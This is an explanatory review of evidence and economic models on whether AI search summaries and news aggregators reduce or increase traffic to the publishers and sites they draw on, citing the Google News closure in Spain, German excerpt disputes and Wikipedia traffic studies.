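# Do AI answers replace or support the sources they draw on? Methods, evidence and uses

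## The dispute between sources and the services that summarise them

Search engines, news aggregators and AI chatbots build their services from pages that other people write. A search engine, for example, copies pages from newspapers and encyclopedias into an index and uses them to help answer questions. The publisher benefits when a reader follows a link, since a visit can bring advertising income, a new subscriber or, on a site such as Wikipedia, a new volunteer editor. Since May 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries above the links on many of its results pages. Publishers say the summaries reduce visits to their sites, while Google says total clicks to websites have held steady.

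A *source* here means a site, publisher or community whose pages a service draws on. An *intermediary* is a service that stands between readers and sources, and a *referral* is a visit to a source that starts from a link on an intermediary. An intermediary is a *substitute* for a source if its presence reduces visits to that source, and a *complement* if it increases them.

Google's guide for website owners uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Google's ranking systems find pages on the subject, a language model runs a few related searches and writes a short answer, and Google shows the answer at the top of the results page with links to some of the pages behind it. Suppose one reader learns from the summary that she should pull the weeds before they seed, and leaves without opening an outside site. Her search is called a *zero-click search*. A second reader sees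 the same summary but wants to know how much herbicide to use per square metre, so he opens a linked page on a gardening site, which gives that site a referral.

These two searches alone do not show whether the summary helped or hurt the gardening site. Without the summary, the first reader might have opened that site, opened a rival's or given up, and the second might still have reached the gardening site through an ordinary result. The dispute is about these alternatives, which nobody observes, and it has legal consequences. In September 2025 the US judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, refused to order an opt-out that would let publishers withhold their pages from its AI products. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) recounts that no publisher had testified and that Mehta wrote, "there can be no cure without evidence to support it".

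### From link lists to chatbots

Intermediaries differ in how much a reader can learn before clicking. A plain list of links gives the least: a title, an address and a line or two of text for each result. Anyone who wants more has to open a page.

News aggregators such as Google News show headlines and short extracts from many publications on one screen. Some readers only skim the headlines, but the aggregator has no articles of its own, and its main function is to send readers to the publications.

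Featured snippets and knowledge panels can answer a question on the results page. A *featured snippet* is a passage that Google copies from one page and shows above the results, with a link to that page. A *knowledge panel* is a box of facts, such as a birth date or a population, often taken from Wikipedia. A reader who wanted only that information can stop there. Zero-click searches are therefore older than generative AI. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, makes the same point in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025), which mentions sports scores and the Knowledge Graph, the database behind the panels, as earlier features that left some people with no need to click.

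*AI Overviews* are the summaries in the lawn example. Google's Gemini models generate them, and *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they reach more than two billion people a month. Google added them to ordinary search in the US in May 2024 and had extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025. They do not appear for every search. A featured snippet quotes one page and links to it, whereas an AI Overview combines several pages in new wording, so it is less obvious which page a reader should open to learn more.

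In May 2025, Google introduced *AI Mode*, a conversational version of search. Readers get a written answer with some links and can ask follow-up questions, each of which might once have been a separate search with its own list of results.

Chatbots, by contrast, began with AI answers and added web search later. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, answering from what it had learned in training. OpenAI added web search for paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, for free users with accounts that December, and for people without accounts on February 5, 2025. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) cites a November 2026 report by OpenAI that ChatGPT was handling a fifth as many searches as Google, not counting requests it answers without searching the web. The European Commission had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" that August.

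### How an AI system writes an answer from web pages

*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the steps Google published in November 2026. Google's systems first take the ranked results for the reader's query, check that they are relevant, and pass text snippets from those pages to the model. The model may then run further searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". For the lawn query, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The model writes an answer from the search results, and the system cites and links to pages that support the answer. Finally, the system chooses which of these links to show and how to display them, balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sites.

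In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or grounding, a system retrieves documents and then generates text from them. This last step seems to mean that a page can support an answer without getting a visible link. Even when a page does get one, the answer already contains part of its content by the time the reader sees the link.

Training is a different use of the same pages. Before a model answers questions, its developer trains it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next. A gardening page in that text may affect what the model writes about dandelions years later, but the model doesn't fetch the page to write that answer and need not link to it. Training also doesn't cover anything published after it ended, so questions about current prices or events call for retrieval. Shi and colleagues point out that only some ChatGPT sessions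 involve a web search. A request to check a calculation or draft a letter may not need one.

In practice, AI search engines mix information from the pages they retrieve with the model's internal knowledge. A researcher told Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, that it was unclear how often four early AI search engines, including Bing Chat and YouChat, relied on each. A count of referrals from links therefore covers only part of what a source may have contributed.

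### What publishers and Google claim

Publishers argue that a reader with a factual question may get the answer from Google's summary before reaching the *organic* (unpaid) results, because the summary sits above them and pushes them down the screen. They say a citation does not make up for this, because a reader can see it and still not open the page. The Independent Publishers Alliance made this case to the European Commission in a July 2025 antitrust complaint, which alleged "significant harm to publishers" through lost traffic, readership and revenue. *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports the complaint and quotes Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, as saying that "Google is shifting from being a search engine to an answer engine."

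The complaint was also about choice. At the time, most publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search altogether. In 2026 Google began testing a setting that removes a site from its AI search features without affecting its ranking elsewhere, as it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Publishers who use it give up any traffic from those features.

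Google argues that a summary makes searching easier, so people search more. According to Fortune (2024), Reid told a conference in December 2024 that AI would make search "effortless" and so lead to more queries. In a fuller post in August 2025, Reid wrote that people were asking longer and more complex questions and that the results page was showing more links, which gave sites more chances of a click. Reid argued that someone who asks when the next full moon is may stop at the summary, but someone with a larger question uses it for an overview and then clicks through. Reid also wrote that total organic clicks from Google had been "relatively stable" over the year and that "quality clicks", after which the user does not quickly come back, had risen slightly. Some sites had lost traffic, Reid added, while others, such as forums and video sites, had gained it. Search Engine Land's *Google's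 Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* summarises a later interview in which Reid said that the clicks AI removes are mostly "bounce" clicks, where a person opens a page, takes one fact and leaves.

If that is right, the average quality of clicks would rise even if no source gained anything. Suppose 100 readers reach a site from Google and 40 of them leave within seconds. If a summary means that 20 of those 40 no longer click, the share who stay rises from 60% to 75%, but the number who stay is still 60. The 20 who no longer come might also have seen an advertisement. Reid's statement that the *number* of quality clicks rose is harder to explain this way, but she gave no figures for it. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* noted at the time that Google did not share how many searches led to clicks.

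On December 1, 2026, Google began to show site owners how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and AI Mode, and said that these features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". It added that half of the sites whose links appear there daily get a higher *click-through rate* (clicks divided by the number of times a link appeared) from them than from Google Search overall. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the announcement. The publishing consultant Steven Wilson-Beales found that the claim about click-through rates did not hold for most of the sites he checked, though he did not think them a fair sample of the web. More importantly, he points out in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) that these reports cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced, because they count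 only the visits that happened.

### Why a fall in traffic proves little

Publishers' own before-and-after figures also don't separate the effect of AI summaries from other causes of lost traffic. The American publisher Ziff Davis disclosed that its organic referrals from Google had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the UK's competition regulator that click-through rates fell by 89% in the worst case in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). AI summaries may well account for much of these declines. But over the same months Google revised its ranking systems, readers took up chatbots and video, and public interest moved from one subject to another, and any of these can cut a site's traffic.

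The same objection applies to Google, because "relatively stable" totals are compatible with a large loss from summaries. If growing interest in a site's subject raised its visits by a fifth and summaries then took away a sixth of the new total, its traffic would be unchanged.

Both sides need the *counterfactual*, the traffic a source would have had over the same period without the summaries. The effect of the summaries is actual traffic minus counterfactual traffic. Nobody can observe counterfactual traffic, because the same period cannot be rerun without the summaries, so every method in this field estimates it.

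### Randomised experiments and difference-in-differences

The most reliable estimate comes from a *randomised experiment*. Suppose 1,000 people agree to install a browser extension, and a coin toss decides whether it hides AI Overviews for each person or leaves them in place. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be much alike in age, curiosity, choice of topics and anything else that affects clicking, including things the researchers never thought to measure. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. Suppose people without summaries then open an outside page on 40 of every 100 searches, and people with summaries on 30 (the numbers are invented). The first group's rate is an estimate of the counterfactual, which is how often the second group would have opened outside pages without summaries. The summaries therefore reduce visits to sources by about 10 per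 100 searches, within a margin for chance.

Letting people choose their own group would bias the comparison, because people who switch summaries off probably like opening pages and would click more even with summaries on.

Outside researchers can change what a volunteer's browser displays, but they cannot make Google launch a product in randomly chosen countries. They can instead use *difference-in-differences*, because Google launched AI Overviews at different times in different places. The method compares the change in a group that got the feature with the change over the same period in a group that did not.

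*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares the English and German versions of 499,927 Wikipedia articles. About 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, where AI Overviews became standard in May 2024. Readers of the German edition are mostly in Germany, where Google did not begin the default rollout until 2025. The table gives the average monthly visits per article from search engines.

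| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222.13 | 3,559.10 | −15.7% |
| German | 624.45 | 556.75 | −10.8% |

Someone with only the top row might blame AI Overviews for a fall of nearly 16%. But the German articles lost almost 11% with no AI Overviews in the default results. The two periods also cover different seasons, which may be part of the reason. The method uses the German change to fill in the missing English counterfactual. German articles kept 89.2% of their search visits. Had the English ones done the same, they would have had about 3,764 visits a month each. They had 3,559, which is about 205 fewer, or 5.45% below the counterfactual. As a formula:

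(3,559.10 ÷ 4,222.13) ÷ (556.75 ÷ 624.45) − 1 = −0.0545

The textbook version subtracts the changes instead of dividing them. That would mislead here because the English articles started with nearly seven times as many visits as the German ones. The English articles lost 663 visits each and the German articles lost 68, and the difference of 595 is almost three times the proportional estimate.

The calculation depends on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without AI Overviews the English and German articles would have changed in the same proportion. No data can confirm this, because it concerns what would have happened. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan support the assumption by showing that search traffic to the two editions moved together in the five months before the launch, but something could still have affected only one edition afterwards. The US presidential election of November 2024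 could have drawn extra readers to English articles and hidden part of a loss. If English-language readers took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did, the estimated effect of AI Overviews would include the resulting loss of traffic.

The comparison group must also be unaffected by the feature. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan considered comparing visits from search engines with visits that reach Wikipedia through links on other websites. They rejected the idea because AI Overviews may also reduce traffic to those websites, and therefore the number of readers who follow their links to Wikipedia. Instead, they used French articles as a second comparison group and estimated a fall of 4.82%. This agrees with the first figure, so it is less likely that something peculiar to German readers produced that result, but a shock confined to English-language readers would distort both estimates.

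## How an answer can take visits from a source or send them

A reader who learns from Google's summary when to pull her weeds has no reason to open the gardening site that would have told her. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) calls this the *replacement effect*. The *discovery effect* occurs when another reader sees a link in the same summary to a small forum on clay soils, which he had never heard of, and opens it. The change in a source's visits is the discovery effect minus the replacement effect, so a summary that replaces some visits may be either a substitute or a complement.

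### Newspapers and an aggregator

Economists worked out a version of this trade-off before AI summaries existed. *News Aggregators and Competition Among Newspapers on the Internet* (Jeon and Nasr, 2014) models two newspapers and an aggregator that, like Google News, has a home page but no articles of its own. The newspapers sit at opposite ends of a line that represents political opinion. There are readers at every point on the line, and they like a newspaper less the farther it is from them. Each newspaper chooses its quality, µ, which is the share of the day's issues it covers well. Higher quality costs more, and neither newspaper can afford to cover more than half of the issues well.

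Each reader picks one home page, spends one unit of attention on it, and then clicks only on the well-covered stories. If every story were good, she would spend δ units on articles, so she spends δµ units on the articles of a newspaper of quality µ. The newspapers are free and earn advertising money in proportion to attention. The aggregator links to the best article on each issue, so a reader who switches to it finds more good articles, but also more from the newspaper she disagrees with. The readers who switch are therefore those near the middle of the line.

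Suppose the newspapers cover different issues well, and the aggregator takes a share *b* of all readers from each of them. The attention each newspaper receives then changes by

−b + b × δµ = b(δµ − 1)

The term −b is the *business-stealing effect*, the attention that readers who switch to the aggregator used to give the newspaper's home page. They still click on the newspaper's good stories, so it loses none of their article reading. The term b × δµ is the *readership-expansion effect*, the attention gained from readers who switched from the rival and now find this newspaper's good articles too. As an invented example, suppose 100 readers are divided equally between the newspapers until the aggregator takes 20 from each. If δµ is 1.5, each newspaper loses 20 units of attention on its home page and gains 30 on its articles. If δµ is 0.5, it gains only 10 and is worse off. The newspapers would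 then do better to cover the same stories, because the aggregator would have nothing to add.

The aggregator also changes how much a newspaper gains from a good article. Without it, a newspaper that improves takes readers from its rival, which then invests less because any good story it writes has a smaller audience. With the aggregator, if the newspapers specialise in different issues, an improvement at one draws more readers to the aggregator, where they also find the other's good articles. Each newspaper then has more reason to improve when the other does. Business stealing weakens this incentive, because readers can reach a good article through the aggregator, so it no longer brings many of them to the newspaper's home page.

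With only two newspapers, Jeon and Nasr find that quality rises whenever the newspapers specialise, because they do so only if δµ is above 1. Profits may still fall, since both newspapers now spend more on reporting. In an extension, Jeon and Nasr add many small news sites that have almost no readers without the aggregator and always want to be in it. The two newspapers can then no longer deprive the aggregator of material, and their quality can rise or fall depending on δ. Jeon and Nasr infer that δµ is above 1, and that the aggregator raises quality, from studies in which extra content on Google News raised traffic to outlets already listed there. In the abstract of their 2016 article, they still state that quality rises only if readership expansion is large enough relative to business stealing.

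That inference may not carry over to AI summaries. In the model, a reader of the aggregator clicks on every good article, so the aggregator replaces a newspaper's home page but not its articles. An AI summary can replace both. If only a share *q* of the aggregator's readers click through and the rest of the model stays the same, the change for each newspaper becomes b((2q − 1)δµ − 1). In the invented example with δµ at 1.5, the newspaper gains only if fewer than one in six of these readers stop at the summary. If half of them stop there, the newspaper loses however good its articles are.

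Other models do include readers who stop early. Jeon (2018), in *Economics of News Aggregators*, describes one by Dellarocas, Katona and Rand in which the aggregator increases visits to the best site if enough readers click through, and always reduces visits to the worst. When sites cannot link to one another, their quality falls as more readers stay on the aggregator. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) treats AI as a competitor with content of its own. Producers in that model invest in qualities that readers of all tastes value, partly to win over readers whose tastes they otherwise match badly. AI attracts those readers, which lowers the return on this investment, and the return falls further when the AI is more reliable.

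### Facts and discussion

How many readers stop at the summary should depend on what they are looking for. Zhang and colleagues apply a distinction that the economist Phillip Nelson drew in 1970 between a *search good*, such as a dress, which a buyer can judge before paying, and an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, which a buyer can judge only by consuming it. They treat "What is the capital of France?" as a request for a search good because a reader can evaluate the answer from a summary alone. Someone who asks "What is it like to live in Paris?" wants residents' own accounts, including their disagreements. A reader can learn from a summary that such a discussion exists, but the summary is a poor replacement for it. Visits should therefore fall for facts, where summaries mostly replace the source, and rise for discussion, where they mostly help readers find it. When Zhang and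 colleagues tested the idea on Reddit, activity rose in both factual and experience-based communities, but it rose more in the experience-based ones.

Nelson's distinction fits information imperfectly. Shoppers who inspect a dress must still buy it to wear it, but readers learn a fact by inspecting it. For facts, a summary that lets readers judge a page also gives them what the page offers, so the expected loss of visits is larger than the comparison with ordinary search goods suggests.

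Most pages also mix the two kinds. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of the theory, recommends applying "search" and "experience" to a good's attributes instead of the whole good. A restaurant review, for instance, contains an address and an account of an evening there. A summary might keep away readers who wanted the address and send some who want the account, and the net change in visits depends on how many there are of each.

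Shi and colleagues make a slightly different distinction, between needs the answer can meet and needs only the website can meet. A reader may still have to visit a site for things other than discussion, such as examining detailed evidence, using an interactive tool or completing a purchase. The needs an answer can meet also change as products change. A static summary of life in Paris leaves a curious reader with questions, which a conversational interface lets him ask without leaving Google. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the discovery effect to weaken as the interface becomes more interactive.

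Excerpts can also help a source by showing readers that it is good. In a model by Huang that Jeon describes, readers cannot see a newspaper's quality before they visit, so without an aggregator the newspaper has no reason to invest in quality and the market collapses. Excerpts let readers judge the quality first, which makes good articles profitable. But the aggregator tends to choose excerpts that are too long, because it ignores the visits the newspaper loses when readers learn enough from the excerpt.

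### Searches and clicks per search

Even if a summary lowers clicks on every search where it appears, total visits need not fall. For visits that start on a search engine,

visits = number of searches × clicks per search

Google claims that people search more, while publishers complain mainly about fewer clicks per search. Suppose readers make 1,000 gardening searches a day, with 0.6 clicks per search, which gives 600 visits. Google then shows a summary on 400 of these searches, and clicks on those fall to 0.4 per search, so total visits drop to 520. If readers like the summaries and make 200 extra searches a day, all with a summary and 0.4 clicks each, visits return to 600, but from 1,200 searches at an average of 0.5 clicks. Some gardening sites may still have lost visits to others.

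AI Overviews could reduce clicks per search without reducing total visits if they led people to search more. To check this, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, counted both searches and clicks when they hid Overviews from some users. Hiding Overviews did not change the number of searches, so the lower clicks per search with Overviews meant fewer visits. Agarwal and Sen later estimated that clicks per search fell by 39.8% on searches where an Overview appeared. The number of such searches would have had to rise by about two-thirds to make up for this.

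*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) covers AI search inside a single publisher's archive. Readers there opened fewer articles per search but searched more often, and ended up reading slightly more articles each. The paper notes that the extra searches stayed with the publisher. When readers use an outside service such as Google or Perplexity, their follow-up searches may stay on that service, increasing its use without increasing the publisher's readership.

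The formula also leaves out what happens after the first visit. A reader who comes to Wikipedia from Google may follow internal links to three more articles, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that their estimate doesn't count these further visits when the first is lost. For chatbots, the formula needs a second term, because a chatbot sends some referrals but, as Shi and colleagues explain, may also replace conventional searches that would have sent others. A site could therefore receive a large share of all chatbot referrals and still have fewer visits than before.

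### Display, availability and inclusion

Studies of AI summaries measure at least three quantities, and people often quote one as if it were another. The *effect per display* is the change in clicks on searches where the answer appears. In the gardening example, it was a loss of 0.2 clicks per search, or 33%. The *effect of availability* is the change in a source's total visits when the intermediary launches the feature, whether or not an answer appears on a given search. For all the gardening sites combined, this effect was zero once readers had made their extra searches. The *effect of inclusion* is the change in one source's visits when the feature uses that source, given that the feature exists either way.

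Availability and inclusion can have opposite signs. The table gives daily visits for two rival sites, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Site A | Site B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Summary uses both sites | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Site A alone opts out | 15 | 23 | 38 |

Each site loses 10 visits a day when the summary launches, so the effect of availability is −10. If site A then opts out, the summary still answers readers' questions from site B's pages but no longer links to site A, whose visits fall from 20 to 15. The effect of inclusion for site A is 20 − 15, or +5, and it would be the same for site B if B opted out instead. Each site gets more visits by staying in the summary than by opting out alone, even though both get fewer than before the launch.

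The summaries would have reduced site A's traffic by a third from its original level. A manager who then tried the opt-out for a month would see visits fall by a quarter, and might wrongly conclude that the summaries were good for the site. A publisher who measured the loss from the launch could make the opposite mistake and expect to recover those visits by opting out.

If these were the only two sites on the web, they could protect themselves by leaving together. The summary would have nothing to draw on, each site would be back at 30, and a site that returned alone would get only 23. Jeon and Nasr likewise find that a joint exit by the newspapers is always stable in their basic model. But when they add many small outlets and δµ is above 1, neither newspaper wants to opt out. Few sites appear to have left AI Overviews after Google removed the search penalty for doing so. Liu (2026) similarly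 argues in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that each publisher gains from being cited, but publishers as a group may lose, and no single site can change this by leaving. Excerpt length poses the same problem. Jeon notes that newspapers may all prefer short excerpts but be unable to keep to them, because each can win clicks from the others by allowing a longer one.

### Revenue, readers and future pages

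Some visits earn a publisher more than others. In Jeon's version of the model, a newspaper's traffic can rise while its profit falls, because a home-page view typically brings in more advertising money than an article view. Suppose an aggregator takes away 100 home-page views and sends 150 article views worth half as much each. The newspaper gains 50 views overall but loses the advertising income of 25 home-page views. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits also help a publisher win subscribers, build its brand and learn what its audience wants, so a payment for each citation could leave much of the loss uncovered. Wikipedia sells neither advertising nor subscriptions, so it would lose no income from either if its visits fell by the same amount.

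Readers may benefit when an answer replaces a visit, because someone who gets a correct answer without opening a page saves time. In Jeon and Nasr's model, every reader is better off when the newspapers specialise, even if the newspapers earn less. But fewer clicks don't prove that readers have benefited, because a reader who believes a wrong summary doesn't click either. Agarwal and Sen also hid AI Overviews from some people and found that they reported no worse an experience of searching than people who still had them.

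The effect on future output is harder to derive from visits, because it depends on how producers respond. In Jeon and Nasr's analysis, newspapers can invest more while earning less. *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less favourable path, in which the summaries improve search now, but the loss of traffic discourages good new content and users eventually leave, which hurts the search engine too. A search company that foresaw this would have some reason to keep sending visits. *AI and the Collapse of the www* argues that it will still send too few if it doesn't fully account for the content that will go unwritten. Visits also provide information about which sources are good, so losing them can weaken ordinary search and push readers further towards AI answers.

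Such damage could stay hidden for some time, because publishers may all keep their pages open to AI even when they are nearly ready to leave. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models publishers who can close their pages to AI and earn money elsewhere, but only at a cost. As answers absorb more traffic, the alternatives start to pay better than search visits, but no publisher leaves until the difference covers the cost of leaving. Past that point the best publishers leave first, because they can earn the most elsewhere, and the average quality of the pages that remain open begins to fall.

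## What happened when news aggregators were closed or lost content

On December 16, 2014, Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News, shortly before a new law took effect in January 2015. The law, which Spain's larger newspapers had lobbied for, required aggregators to pay publishers for links with excerpts and did not let publishers waive the fee. Google gave only five days' notice, and its reasons for closing were unrelated to how much news people were reading. If Google News had been taking more visits from newspapers than it sent them, the newspapers' traffic should have risen after it closed.

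### The closure of Google News in Spain

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, tracked individual readers in Spain who browsed with Microsoft products and had agreed to share their records for research. They paired 2,317 Google News users with 2,317 non-users whose reading was similar from January 7, 2015, after Google News had closed in Spain. By then both groups had the same ways of finding news, so similar reading suggests similar tastes. What each non-user read before the closure is therefore an estimate of what the matched Google News user would have read without the aggregator.

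While Google News was open, its users viewed 19.7% more news pages than the users they were matched with. This difference, the paper's headline figure of about 20%, includes views of Google News's own pages. On publishers' sites alone, the difference was 9.6%, which the table breaks down.

| Publishers | All pages | Articles | Home pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +9.6% | +28.8% | −8.5% |
| 20 largest | +2.2%* | +20.1% | −13.7% |
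| Smaller | +26.3% | +44.6% | +4.6%* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero. The percentages are differences in logarithms, which understate large gains: 44.6 corresponds to about 56% more article views.*

Google News was therefore a substitute for publishers' home pages and a complement to their articles. For the 20 largest publishers, the two effects roughly cancelled out in page views, though perhaps not in revenue, since home-page views usually earn more. Smaller publishers had few home-page readers to lose and gained many article readers. Google News users also spent 17% more time on publishers' sites than their matches did, so they were not just glancing at the articles.

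The effect also varied by type of news. Athey and colleagues call a topic scarce for a reader if her usual newspapers cover it less than newspapers in general do. When Google News closed, reading of scarce news in the first hours after publication fell by almost 70%, while reading of older, well-covered news fell by less than 20%. Reading of hard news, meaning everything except sport and celebrities, fell more than reading of sport and celebrity news. These differences make sense if the aggregator mainly helped readers discover stories. A reader can find a well-covered story on her newspaper's home page, but she has no easy way to find one that her newspaper has missed.

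Readers replaced some of the news reading they lost. Before the closure, Google News users did 24% of their news reading through Google News. Afterwards they read less news in total, and direct visits and searches made up that 24% share instead. Counting referrals from Google News would therefore have overstated how much news reading it added.

Matching people on their later behaviour could bias the comparison if Google News users are keener on news than other people. A pair who read equal amounts in early 2015 might then consist of a keen reader in a slow month and a casual reader in a busy one, and their reading would differ before the closure even if Google News had no effect. Two checks reduce this concern. The groups read almost the same amount in the three weeks after the closure, a period Athey and colleagues had not used for matching. They also tried matching on reading before the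 closure, which should bias the result in the opposite direction, and got qualitatively similar results. They still have to assume that Google News left no lasting habits, and their records cover only desktop computers and a few months.

Calzada and Gil (2016), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, studied the same event using data on visits to whole news sites from the web-measurement company SimilarWeb. They compared Spanish outlets with French ones, whose edition of Google News stayed open, and estimated an 11% fall in daily visits. The version published in 2020 gives a range of 8% to 14%, with larger losses at outlets that had fewer visits to begin with. It compared 50 Spanish outlets with French and Italian ones, according to *A Google Tax May Be a Bad Idea After All*, a summary from Gil's own business school, Smith School of Business.

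France was an awkward comparison because the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, three weeks after the closure, sharply increased French news traffic. That would make Spanish outlets look as if they had lost readers, so the draft handles that week separately. Gradual differences between the two countries' traffic trends are harder to correct for. When Calzada and Gil allowed for a different French trend, the draft's estimated loss fell from about 20% to 11%. Results for particular kinds of outlet are even less stable. The loss was larger among outlets with many foreign visitors in the draft, but among those with few in the published version.

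Calzada and Gil's 11% is a loss across all of an outlet's visitors, while Athey and colleagues found a loss of about 10% among people who used Google News. Athey and colleagues nevertheless regard the 11% as close confirmation of their own result. If Google News users did a third of all news reading (an invented share), a 10% fall in their reading would lower total page views by about 3%. Part of the gap may come from counting visits instead of pages, because someone who opens single articles from an aggregator makes many short visits. Part of the 8% to 14% may also be a Spanish decline unrelated to Google News.

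The same doubt applies to the draft's figures on how readers arrived. Direct visits fell by 14% and visits from search engines, which in SimilarWeb's data include Google News, fell by 12%. Calzada and Gil suggest that the aggregator had made readers aware of outlets that they later visited directly, but a general drop in news reading would also produce similar falls in every channel. Athey and colleagues found instead that Google News users made more direct visits after it closed. Their evidence is better on this point because they could follow the same people over time.

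Both teams agree that the closure did not raise publishers' total traffic. In the published version of their study, Calzada and Gil also found signs that advertising revenue fell. Smith School of Business reports that the effect on advertising was weaker on front pages than on the article pages that aggregators link to. So the extra home-page visits do not seem to have made up for the lost article readers, at least on average.

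### German publishers with shorter excerpts or no listing

Germany's law, in force since August 2013, allowed publishers to charge aggregators but exempted short excerpts. In October 2014 Google announced that it would show longer excerpts and images only for publishers that waived payment. Members of VG Media, which collects fees for publishers, refused, including Axel Springer, the owner of *Bild* and *Die Welt*. From October 23 to November 5 Google listed their articles without the images and longer excerpts it still showed for rivals. Axel Springer then accepted Google's terms.

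Because the aggregator stayed open and only some sources became less prominent in it, this is close to an effect of inclusion. The published study found no significant change in visits across all the outlets that had refused, but an 8% fall at those controlled by Axel Springer. The Axel Springer result covers one company over two weeks and was singled out after the wider group had shown no clear change. In the draft, the fall was 7%, and it was significant only in the second week once Calzada and Gil allowed for differences between types of outlet. The draft's comparison outlets were also German, and some of them probably gained readers that Axel Springer lost, which would exaggerate the difference.

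Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, reported much larger losses at the time. He said that the downgraded search listings had reduced traffic by nearly 40% and that traffic from Google News had fallen by almost 80%. If the first figure refers to visits from search, it is compatible with the study. Search engines supplied about 26% of visits to the German outlets in the draft's sample, so losing 40% of those would reduce total visits by about 10%.

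Three smaller German aggregators, GMX, Web.de and T-Online, had gone further that August and removed VG Media's members altogether while still listing other outlets. *Competing for attention on digital platforms* (Meyer, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) compared 57 local news outlets that lost their listings with 83 that kept them. It used audited counts of monthly visits, which are more reliable than estimates from a panel of users. On average, removal made no difference to visits. But a large outlet, at the 75th percentile of size, lost about 4% of its visits, while a small one, at the 25th percentile, gained about 17%. Outlets that covered many subjects lost visits, while specialised ones gained.

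Meyer and colleagues explain this as competition for attention. Readers can't judge an article before they open it, so on a crowded page they choose names they know. Readers who would otherwise have gone to a small newspaper's site see a better-known newspaper's story beside its own and click on that instead. The reason they would return after the small newspaper's stories were removed is less clear, because the aggregators still listed its rivals. Perhaps people who wanted their local newspaper went to its site when they no longer found it on the aggregator.

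This looks like the reverse of Spain, where smaller publishers depended most on Google News, but the two events were different. In Spain every outlet lost the aggregator at once, so the result includes all the reading it had generated. The German aggregators kept their readers, and the study mostly measures how those readers were divided among outlets. The Spanish study also counts any outlet outside the national top 20 as small, while in the German study a small outlet is a minor local paper. The German comparison also covers a long period, with 18 months of data before March 2013 and 18 months after August 2014. Meyer and colleagues found no such divergence when they tested invented removal dates before the law, but other changes after 2013 could still have affected small members of VG Media differently from small non-members.

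### The removal of Associated Press stories

Around the start of 2010, a contract dispute led Google to remove stories by the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies articles to newspapers, from Google News. Google had hosted these stories on its own pages, so people could read them without visiting a newspaper's site. Yahoo! News kept its AP stories. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Content aggregation by platforms*, compared where users of the two services went next. After the removal, Google News users were less likely to explore related coverage in depth, particularly from sources that differed in quality or catered to different tastes.

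Of these events, this one most resembles an AI answer service. A hosted story could have fully satisfied readers, but it seems to have made them want to read more. However, the extra visits went to other news sites, so the result doesn't show that a source gains when an intermediary carries that source's text. The data also recorded only the sites people opened immediately after the aggregator. If a reader gave up on Google News and went straight to a newspaper later in the day, that visit would not be counted as a gain, so the study cannot measure the change in newspapers' total traffic.

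Additions to Google News had a similar effect. Calzada and Gil's draft describes an earlier paper by Athey and Mobius on a 2009 feature that gave French readers local headlines if they entered a postcode. Clicks from Google News to local outlets rose by 13%, and direct visits to them rose by 5%, presumably because some readers discovered a local site and returned to it. Dellarocas, Sutanto and colleagues (2016) note in *Attention Allocation in Information-Rich Environments* that the effect faded with time.

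Facebook withdrew news on a larger scale, in Australia for about a week in February 2021 and in Canada from August 2023. These withdrawals are weaker evidence about search, because publishers post many of the links on Facebook themselves and people often come across the links while looking at something else.

### What longer excerpts do to clicks

Dellarocas and colleagues ran a randomised experiment that varied only how much readers could learn before clicking, which none of these events did. They used Newscron, a Swiss news app. An iPhone user who chose a story saw a headline, the opening of an article and usually a picture, with a button that led to the full text on the newspaper's site. For two weeks in 2012, the app randomly set the length of the opening each time, from 98 to 343 characters (roughly 50 words at the longest). The results below are for stories with a single article.

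| Length of excerpt (characters) | Share of displays that led to a click |
|---|---|
| 98 | 71.7% |
| 147 | 66.5% |
| 196 | 62.1% |
| 245 | 59.0% |
| 294 | 55.4% |
| 343 | 54.9% |

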